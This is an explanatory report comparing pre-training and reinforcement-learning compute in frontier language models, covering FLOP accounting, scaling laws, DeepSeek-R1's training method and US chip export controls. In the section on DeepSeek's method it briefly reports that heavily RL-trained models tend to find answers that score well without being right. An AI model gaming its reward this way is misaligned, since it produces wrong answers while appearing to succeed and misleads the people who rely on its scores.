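# Pre-training and post-training compute: which drives frontier AI capability, and what the answer means for chip export controls

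## Pre-training, post-training and how their compute is counted

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training sets the network's billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Developers train them in stages on clusters of thousands of accelerators, which are chips for the parallel arithmetic used in AI, such as Nvidia's H100. The first stage, pre-training, long used nearly all of the computing power, but since 2024 developers have put a fast-growing amount into the later stages, collectively called post-training. Researchers disagree about whether pre-training or post-training accounts for what the best models can do. The answer matters for export controls because the United States restricts exports of advanced accelerators to China,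 and the stages place different demands on a chip.

### From raw text to a finished model

In pre-training, the model predicts the next token at every position in a very large body of text. The training software compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that token more likely. The result, called a base model, has absorbed a great deal of knowledge and can continue any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

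Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes training the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. Base training took about 47 of the 56 days needed to produce the first reasoning version.

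Some developers then add mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text. The term has no agreed definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pre-training and post-training, usually one with extra code, mathematics and instruction-style text. *OctoThinker* (2025) lists further aims, such as handling longer inputs, and reports that the word first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. The mid-training mix for Olmo 3 contained 100 billion tokens. Ettinger and colleagues included worked reasoning in it to prepare the model for post-training, but they still class the phase as base-model training. A skill that appears during post-training may therefore come partly from mid-training text, and developers may differ on whether they count mid-training as "pre-training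 compute".

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. This is still next-token prediction, but on far less text than pre-training uses.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts at a task, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In RL from human preferences, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would choose. The reward model can then score millions of attempts. Developers have used this method mainly to make models helpful and to stop them from assisting with harmful requests. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. Each complete attempt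 is called a rollout, and a reasoning model's rollout can be tens of thousands of tokens long. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which some accelerators generate rollouts while the rest update the model's parameters.

Running a finished model for users is called inference. Generating rollouts is the same operation, so an RL run includes a large amount of inference.

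### Counting operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open model for writing code, derives the cost of a token from the structure of the network. To process one token, the network multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a sum, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. That is the forward pass, and generating text needs nothing more. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. It costs about twice as much, because the software must calculate the effect of changes in both the weights and the inputs. Two plus four gives the standard rule, which goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

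- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- generation compute ≈ 2 × parameters × generated tokens

Both formulas leave out part of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. That part grows with the length of the text, so they undercount most on long documents and long rollouts.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which run only a few of their sub-networks (the experts) for each token. *Estimation*, the methods guide from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, applies the rule only to the active experts.

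An RL token takes more compute than a pre-training token, since the model must first generate it (2 FLOP per parameter) and then learn from it (another 6). *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adds 2 more where developers also run a reference model over the same text. A learned reward model requires further compute for inference. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, split the FLOP of an RL run into rollouts, updates and scoring. They held total compute roughly fixed and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics. With program-checked rewards, the runs that scored best on their own reward typically used about 72% of their compute for updates. With a 7-billion-parameter model grading the reasoning, that figure was about 44%. The models were small and there were few repeat runs, so the percentages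 will not carry over to a frontier laboratory, but there too, two RL runs with the same FLOP total can divide it quite differently among these tasks.

### A worked example: DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese developer DeepSeek gives the necessary figures in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and its pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives:

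6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Anyone who used all 671 billion parameters by mistake would get 6.0 × 10²⁵, about eighteen times too much.

Converting FLOP into GPU-hours (one accelerator running for one hour) requires the chip's peak rate and its utilisation, the share of that peak a job achieves. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak arithmetic rate but slower links between chips. At 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, an H800 could do at most 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the whole of pre-training would take about 923,000 GPU-hours at full utilisation. No large run comes near 100%, because chips wait for data from memory and for results from other chips. At 35% utilisation, the estimate rises to 2.64 million GPU-hours.

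DeepSeek reported that pre-training its V3 model took 2.664 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.3 million at its assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Extending the model to longer inputs took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and post-training took 5,000, or 0.2% of the total.

A later paper from the company allows a second check. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts training compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion under the simple rule. Most of the difference comes from attention. The paper also reports a measured training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours, which agrees with the first report. The network design could have connected 16,384 chips, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the much smaller cluster to "policy and regulatory constraints".

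Utilisation depends on how it is calculated. Zhao and colleagues give 39% for this training if they count half of the attention arithmetic and 44% if they count all of it. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* gives about 23% for the same run, because DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit numbers and Epoch AI divided by the chip's higher 8-bit peak. Each figure is correct under its own convention, so readers comparing utilisation across reports have to check which peak each one used.

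### Why a stage's share changes with the unit

RL performs less arithmetic per GPU-hour than pre-training, chiefly because chips have to wait for data from memory when they generate text one token at a time. In an Epoch AI analysis, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training and 5–20% for RL. If a developer's RL run uses a tenth as many FLOP as its pre-training, it takes a fifth as many GPU-hours at the middle of both ranges (25% and 12.5%). It takes 70% as many if utilisation is 35% for pre-training and 5% for RL, and 7.5% as many if utilisation is 15% for pre-training and 20% for RL.

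The true range for RL may be even lower. The appendix to the same analysis uses 1–10%, and measurements from Olmo 3 fall within that range. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) records the GPU-hours and electricity used in each stage. The table below compares its figures for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with FLOP estimates from the counting rule, using 6 FLOP per parameter for each pre-training token and 8 for each RL token.

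| Measure | Pre-training | RL | RL relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 5.5 trillion | 18.7 billion | 0.3% |
| FLOP (estimate) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 0.5% |
| GPU-hours | 1,050,287 | 95,900 | 9% |
| Data-centre electricity | 1,423 MWh | 98 MWh | 7% |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | $2.1 million | $0.19 million | 9% |

So the same RL run comes to either half a percent or nine percent of pre-training, depending on the unit. The implied utilisation is about 1.4%. This is probably somewhat too low, because the token count excludes any rollouts that the developers generated but didn't use in updates. Even twice that figure would be near the bottom of Denain and Wu's lower range.

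Whether updates or generation use more compute in RL also depends on the unit. Updates account for three quarters of the FLOP (6 of every 8), but generation accounts for 71% of the GPU-hours. The chips assigned to updates sat idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for rollouts, even though Morrison and colleagues had already put considerable engineering into reducing that wait.

Training cost is proportional to GPU-hours when every chip has the same hourly price. Denain and Wu allow for prices between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. If a developer generates rollouts on cheaper chips, RL accounts for a smaller share of the cost than of the GPU-hours. If the chips that generated Olmo 3's rollouts had cost $1.50 an hour and all other chips $3.00, RL would have cost about 6% as much as pre-training.

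Published comparisons of RL and pre-training compute often don't state their unit. Khatri and colleagues write that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model made by applying RL to DeepSeek-V3's base model, used 3.75% of the pre-training compute. That figure is a ratio of GPU-hours (100,000 to 2.664 million). Epoch AI, in a joint article with Google DeepMind's AI Policy Perspectives newsletter, put the RL compute for the same model at a fifth of pre-training. Pre-training used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and doing a fifth of that in 100,000 GPU-hours would have required the chips to run at nearly twice their 16-bit peak, so Epoch's estimate must have been too high. The share by FLOP is more likely below 3.75% than above it.

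### Three meanings of "matters more"

When people argue over whether pre-training or post-training matters more, they are often answering different questions.

Some people say a training stage drives a capability if the model could not have the capability without it. Pre-training meets this test more clearly than post-training, because RL can only reinforce attempts that the model already makes now and then, and a network with random parameters would produce nothing worth rewarding. Supervised fine-tuning is easier to drop, and Ettinger and colleagues trained one set of Olmo 3 models with RL directly on the base model. But if a model needs pre-training to reason at all and RL to reason well, both stages are indispensable, and this test doesn't show which one should get more chips.

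Others mean the gain from the next unit of compute. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score rose from 48% to 77%. Epoch AI thinks the extra training likely used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have changed very little. The comparison is only suggestive, because OpenAI has not confirmed the link between the models, and o1 also reasons for longer before it answers, which raises scores but uses more inference compute. Post-training also may not be the better use of extra compute at every scale. In experiments on much smaller models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that additional pre-training was the better use of compute at low budgets, and that the best share for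 RL rose as the total budget grew.

The remaining sense is the share of spending. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training took 90–99% of training compute when the European Union was drafting its AI Act, and it still took most of the compute in Olmo 3's final runs. These shares depend heavily on what is counted, since final runs are a minority of what developers spend on research computing. RL took about 8% of GPU-hours in Olmo 3's final runs, but 17% once Morrison and colleagues included earlier experiments and failed attempts. A large share of spending is also weak evidence of a large marginal gain. A developer may spend heavily on a stage because it is unavoidable, or lightly on one that has produced gains so far but that nobody yet knows how to scale.

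A chip with modest arithmetic speed and fast memory is poorly suited to pre-training but can be good for generating rollouts. If the next gains come mostly from RL, an export rule that limits only arithmetic speed may leave a rival with the hardware it most needs.

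## 2020–2023: Scaling laws and the first chip controls

When the United States first restricted exports of AI chips to China, in October 2022, developers spent nearly all their training compute on pre-training. By then, researchers had fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that relate a model's pre-training loss (its average error in predicting the next token of unseen text) to its size, the amount of training text and the compute used. The loss fell so smoothly as compute rose that developers could forecast it. It therefore seemed that a government could hold back a rival country's models by limiting that country's compute.

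### Two scaling laws

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained many small models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* they fitted a power law to each of three quantities, for cases where the other two were not holding the model back:

- L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076
- L(D) = (D₀ / D)^0.095
- L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is the loss, N the number of parameters (excluding the tables that turn tokens into numbers), D the number of training tokens, and C the training compute, provided the developer divides it well between N and D. N₀, D₀ and C₀ are fitted constants that depend on details such as how the software splits text into tokens. The exponents, which are the main finding, determine how quickly the loss falls as N, D or C grows. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. Ten times the compute lowers it by about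 11%, and a thousand times by about 29%. Returns diminish steadily, but Kaplan and colleagues found no sign of the trend ending at the largest scales they tried.

They also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and training text. The best model size rose as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27, so most extra compute should go into a larger model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model learns more from each token and so reaches a given loss with less text. This is why model size should grow faster even though the exponent relating loss to data is higher than the one relating loss to parameters. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and later models of up to 530 billion parameters were trained on about the same amount of text.

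Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer. This DeepMind team trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted one formula to all the results:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain with a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The second term is the loss added by a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by limited training text. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The N that minimises this loss for a fixed compute budget, with C = 6ND from the counting rule, grows as C to the power β / (α + β). The fitted value of that power was 0.46. Two other methods, which estimated the best model size more directly from the training runs, gave 0.50 and 0.49. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate.

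Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every model, so the loss measured partway through was higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached. This made training on less text look less effective than it was. Most of the Kaplan models were also much smaller, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute budgets. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the data behind one of Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods and challenged the confidence intervals of its fit. The other two methods do not depend on that fit.

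### Dividing a budget

Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates come to about 20 tokens for each parameter: 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, for example, and 205 billion for one with 10 billion. Suppose a developer has 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, which is what DeepMind spent on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. If D = 20N, then C = 6ND becomes C = 120N², and:

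- N = √(5.76 × 10²³ / 120) ≈ 69 billion parameters
- D = 20 × 69 billion ≈ 1.4 trillion tokens

Hoffmann and colleagues trained almost exactly this model and named it Chinchilla. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and used the same training compute, but it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. The cost of training limited them to this one comparison at large scale.

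With ten times the compute, the Chinchilla law would multiply both parameters and training tokens by about 3.2, giving 220 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. From the same starting point, Kaplan's exponents would give roughly 385 billion parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens.

Many developers have since gone well past 20 tokens per parameter. Olmo 3's larger model was trained on about 170. Training a small model for longer than the optimum wastes some training compute, but the model takes less compute to run, both for users and for generating rollouts.

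### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

By the counting rule, training GPT-3 took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, released in March 2023, but Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists it as the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP, at least 32 times as much as GPT-3. This fits the wider trend, in which Epoch AI finds that training compute grew four to five times a year. At that rate, compute would have risen from GPT-3's level to between 1.6 and 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP after 34 months.

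Better hardware explains part of the growth, but Epoch AI attributes most of it to higher spending. Developers were buying more chips, and an export rule can interfere with those purchases.

Under the Kaplan law, a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute ends up with a loss about 12% higher, whatever the scale. Both laws describe only next-token prediction, so they don't show what a model with 12% higher loss will be unable to do, though Chinchilla's exam scores suggest that lower loss brings better performance. Inferring that a developer with less compute will have a less capable model also assumes that pre-training will remain the most important stage.

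### October 2022: fast arithmetic combined with fast links

A training run's compute is the product of the number of chips, their peak arithmetic rate, their utilisation and the running time. The first US rule restricted the peak rate directly and utilisation indirectly, through the links between chips, but did not limit the number of chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send China any chip that met both of these tests:

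- its peak rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, was 4,800 or more
- its connections to other chips, excluding volatile memory, could carry 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more in total, counting both directions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, would review most license applications with a presumption of denial. Multiplying the number of operations by their bit length makes different number formats comparable, so 300 trillion 16-bit operations count the same as 600 trillion 8-bit ones.

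Links between chips matter because a pre-training run is a single job spread over thousands of expensive chips, which sit idle when they exchange data too slowly. Each group of chips processes its own share of the text and calculates how the parameters should change. All the groups must then combine their results before the next step can start. If the model is too big for one chip's memory, the chips within a group must also exchange intermediate results during the step.

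For a model of Chinchilla's size, one full set of weight updates in 16-bit numbers takes up 140 gigabytes (70 billion × 2 bytes). A chip with links of 600 GB/s, half in each direction, needs at least 0.47 seconds to send them. At 400 GB/s, it needs at least 0.70 seconds. Engineers can avoid part of the delay by having the chip send the first updates while it computes the rest.

Nvidia's leading data-centre chips, the A100 and the newer H100, met both tests. The controls applied only to chips that met both, so Nvidia could comply by changing only the links. Its A800, a version of the A100 for China, ran them at 400 GB/s instead of 600 (Euronews, 2022). Nvidia said buyers could not reprogram the chip to go faster, which was necessary because the rule also covered chips "programmable to" reach the limit. Nvidia adapted the H100 in the same way to make the H800. Before the controls, Nvidia had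 expected about $400 million in quarterly sales to China (Fortune, 2023).

An analyst quoted in ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List* called the slower links a significant downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips. DeepSeek's later experience suggests that good engineering could make up for much of that downgrade. Its V3 run on H800s achieved higher utilisation, measured against the 16-bit peak, than Denain and Wu assume for pre-training.

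### October 2023: total performance and performance density

After a year of these sales, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that chips just outside the first rule could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the link test in the main control with two measures. (BIS states in one of the document's replies to public comments that the test remains, but the text of the control does not contain it.)

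Total processing performance (TPP) is a tidier version of the 2022 arithmetic measure:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers' datasheets count a multiply-accumulate as two operations. An exporter can therefore multiply the datasheet's figure for operations per second by the bit length. If the results differ between number formats, the exporter must use the highest. Exporters must ignore the faster rates that manufacturers advertise for sparse data, where the chip skips zeros.

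Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of its logic silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. BIS wanted to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones that were just as powerful together, which meant controlling chips with a TPP as low as 1,600. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) point out that a TPP limit of 1,600 alone would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and gaming cards. Older designs do less arithmetic per square millimetre, so the density test excludes most of them.

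For data-centre chips going to China, the thresholds were:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | Licence, usually refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, usually refused |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, with a 25-day review |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, with a 25-day review |

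Chips for other uses, such as gaming, needed only advance notice if their TPP was 4,800 or more, and nothing below that.

Dropping the link test was enough to capture the A800 and H800, although Export Compliance Daily reported that officials said the new density threshold would do so. The H800 has the same arithmetic rate as the H100, so its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

### How the H20 stayed under the lines

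Nvidia had samples of a replacement, the H20, by 9 November 2023, eight days before the new rule took effect. The H20 uses the H100's silicon design with much of the arithmetic capacity removed. Tom's Hardware gives the 8-bit speeds and memory figures in the table below, and the densities come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024).

| | H100 | H20 |
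|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit rate (trillion operations per second) | 1,980 | 296 |
| TPP (rate × 8) | 15,840 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 |

The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. At a TPP of 2,400, that density would have required advance notice, but between 1,600 and 2,400 the requirement starts at a density of 3.2. Nvidia could therefore sell the H20 without a licence or notification under this rule. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) described the new chips as "perfectly straddling the line".

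The H20's large die helped keep its density down. Dividing TPP by density gives an area of about 816 square millimetres for both chips, and the rule counts all of it, including any part that does no useful arithmetic. A chip with the same performance on less than 740 square millimetres would have reached a density of 3.2.

Because the second rule dropped the link-speed test, Nvidia could also restore fast connections between chips. Guru3D lists the H20's links at 900 GB/s, more than twice the A800's speed. The rule thus left Chinese buyers with a chip that was much slower than the H800 at arithmetic but easier to combine in large numbers.

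Neither rule limited memory bandwidth. The 2022 link test explicitly excluded connections to volatile memory, where a chip keeps the model while running it, and the 2023 thresholds concern only arithmetic and silicon area. The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100, and about eight times as much per unit of arithmetic. This bandwidth would matter a great deal once developers needed chips to generate rollouts.

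Even for pre-training, the H20 raised the cost without making a large run impossible. One H100 or H800 can do as much arithmetic per second as 6.7 H20s. At equal utilisation, DeepSeek could have pre-trained V3 in the same 54 days on about 13,700 H20s instead of 2,048 H800s. The larger cluster would have needed far more power and networking, and utilisation would probably have been lower. But no US rule at the time limited how many H20s a company could buy.

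### What officials and analysts expected

In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and would now seek "as large of a lead as possible". BIS cited this remark when it presented the first rule, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), but its own reasons were mostly military, including weapons design, military planning and surveillance. The second rule was more specific about AI and named chips that could train frontier models for uses such as automatic target recognition and cyber attacks.

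BIS put the 2022 controls into force within two weeks of announcing them, and later explained that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. Yet the first rule left the A800 and H800 on sale for about a year, and buyers could keep using their chips after the second rule stopped new shipments.

Few people expected an immediate effect. One commenter told BIS that pressure on China would mount as AI became more important and as chips made elsewhere pulled further ahead of those available to Chinese developers. BIS acknowledged the comment without disputing it. CSET expected Chinese companies to rely on stockpiles and weaker chips, at least in the short term, and to feel more pressure to develop their own chips. It was unsure how far this would slow China's military use of large AI models.

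If the compute used in frontier training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, a stock of chips just large enough for a frontier run in late 2023 can supply only a fifth to a quarter of one a year later, and about 4–6% after two years. As a rough estimate, the shortage should therefore have become serious during 2024 and 2025, unless Chinese developers found more computing power elsewhere. They could buy H20s or domestic chips, or rent computing power. The 2023 rule extended the controls to more than 40 other countries and to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but CSET noted that Chinese companies could still use restricted chips through cloud providers, including American ones.

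## September 2024 to January 2025: Reasoning models and two readings of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, four months after OpenAI introduced o1, DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 in mathematics and nearly matched it in competitive programming. If frontier training runs had kept growing at their earlier rate, Chinese developers should have begun to fall behind during 2024. Both OpenAI and DeepSeek attributed their models' improvement to RL, a stage that used very little compute when BIS wrote its 2022 and 2023 rules.

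### What o1 showed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented o1 as a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers and that learned through RL to try different approaches and correct its own mistakes. OpenAI charted o1's accuracy on the AIME, a 15-question competition for strong American high-school students. Accuracy rose with the compute used for RL and, in a separate chart, with test-time compute, the inference compute the model uses to think about a question.

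Both charts have logarithmic compute axes, so steady gains in accuracy required repeatedly multiplying the compute. OpenAI did not put any amounts on the axes. A comment under *o1 a technical primer*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, warned that the two axes probably cover very different ranges, because a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training but not on answering a question. The charts therefore don't show whether the next dollar should go to RL or to longer thinking.

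On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74% in a single attempt. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. Going from 74% to 93% took roughly a thousand times as much inference compute. More attempts also raised scores in programming. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming, and it scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the normal limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions allowed, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

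The gains were uneven. o1 scored 95% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 60% for GPT-4o, but the scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, were 91% and 88%. Human raters preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. OpenAI also wrote that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining", but didn't explain what they were.

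### DeepSeek's method, step by step

Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek published its training method. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes two models. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying RL to the V3 base model without supervised fine-tuning first. R1 went through several further stages to make its output readable and more useful for everyday tasks.

The RL algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), repeats four operations:

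1. The model writes 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, which makes 512 attempts per training step.
2. A program scores every attempt, giving 1 for a correct mathematical answer, for example, and 0 for a wrong one. A separate reward, with equal weight, encourages the model to mark off its reasoning from its answer.
3. The software compares each score with the average for the same question.
4. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make the better-than-average attempts more likely and the others less likely.

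The comparison in step 3 produces a number called the advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at a question are correct, and ignore the reward for format. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Other success rates give different values:

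| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 16 | no signal | no signal |

Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare success on a hard question. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

In step 4, the software tries to maximise the average of this quantity over all the attempts:

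min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D

A is the advantage, and r is the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. If an update makes a correct attempt in the example 1.2 times as likely, r × A rises from 1.73 to 2.08. The clip function holds r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes the incentive to change an attempt's probability too far at once. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β, which DeepSeek set at 0.001, keeps the penalty for that movement small. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could move a long way over the run.

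GRPO needs less hardware than PPO, the older standard algorithm. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the score an attempt will get. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. In a comparison on a 16-billion-parameter model, Guo and colleagues found that PPO nearly matched GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's advantage is mostly that it needs less memory and compute. They also avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, because a model trained heavily with RL tends to find answers that score well without being right.

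### What R1-Zero gained

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts at problems. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised the final score to 86.7%. The attempts grew much longer during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, although DeepSeek had given the model no examples of that style. After step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. R1-Zero was learning to use more inference compute, which makes it hard to separate the benefit of RL from the benefit of thinking for longer.

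The table below gives DeepSeek's results for R1-Zero and R1, alongside V3 (the ordinary chat model made from the same base) and the December 2024 version of o1. DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science (%) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 | 2061 |
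| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults (%) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot, code editing (%) | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts (%) | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1-Zero improved most on problems with short, checkable answers. It scored far worse than V3 at editing code, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. For R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples, then applied RL. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 correct reasoning samples and added 200,000 samples of other kinds. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on this set and ran a last round of RL that included learned rewards for helpfulness and safety. These stages restored general skills and raised the Codeforces rating by almost 600 points.

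On SimpleQA, R1 remained 17 points behind o1. GPT-4o, o1's probable starting point, was already 13 points ahead of V3. RL seems to have done little to close that gap in factual knowledge, which suggests that knowledge still depended mainly on pre-training.

### A cheap stage on an expensive base

DeepSeek published the cost of the RL in a revision of the paper after releasing the model. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, or 101,000 GPU-hours. That is 3.8% of the GPU-hours for V3's pre-training, in line with Khatri and colleagues' 3.75%. Training R1 took another 41,000 GPU-hours, and creating its fine-tuning data took 5,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total for both models was $294,000.

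The share by FLOP was smaller. With a reference model, each RL token takes about 10 FLOP per active parameter, or 3.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP here. If the 5.3 million attempts averaged 8,000 tokens, which is a guess, the run used:

(5.3 × 10⁶) × 8,000 × (3.7 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10²² FLOP

That is about 0.5% of V3's pre-training compute. If every attempt had run to the maximum length, the figure would have been 2.4%. Counting attention would make both figures somewhat higher.

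These costs start from a base model that already solved 15.6% of AIME problems. On a question with that success rate, a group of 16 attempts has a 93% chance of containing at least one correct answer. With a weaker model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, only 1.6% of groups would contain one, and in nearly all the other groups DeepSeek would have paid for 16 long attempts and learned nothing. Guo and colleagues write that V3's pre-training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, so the base model could already produce plausible solutions for RL to select. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not include these on purpose, but V3 may have learned indirectly from a competitor's more expensive models.

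V3's pre-training, its extension to longer inputs and the work on R1-Zero and R1 add up to 2.93 million GPU-hours, 91% of them for pre-training. This total covers only the runs that DeepSeek chose to count, and omits, for example, failed attempts on V3 and preparatory RL experiments on A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model.

### The argument that the controls had failed

R1's release led to a sharp fall in technology shares and a public argument about export controls. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim report that some people thought DeepSeek's efficiency showed that the controls had backfired and that the United States should lift them. On this view, a shortage of chips had forced Chinese engineers to become more inventive. The controls also no longer seemed to target what mattered, because BIS had tried to keep China from assembling the hardware for very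 large training runs, and DeepSeek had produced a leading reasoning model with a $5.6 million base model and a short RL run.

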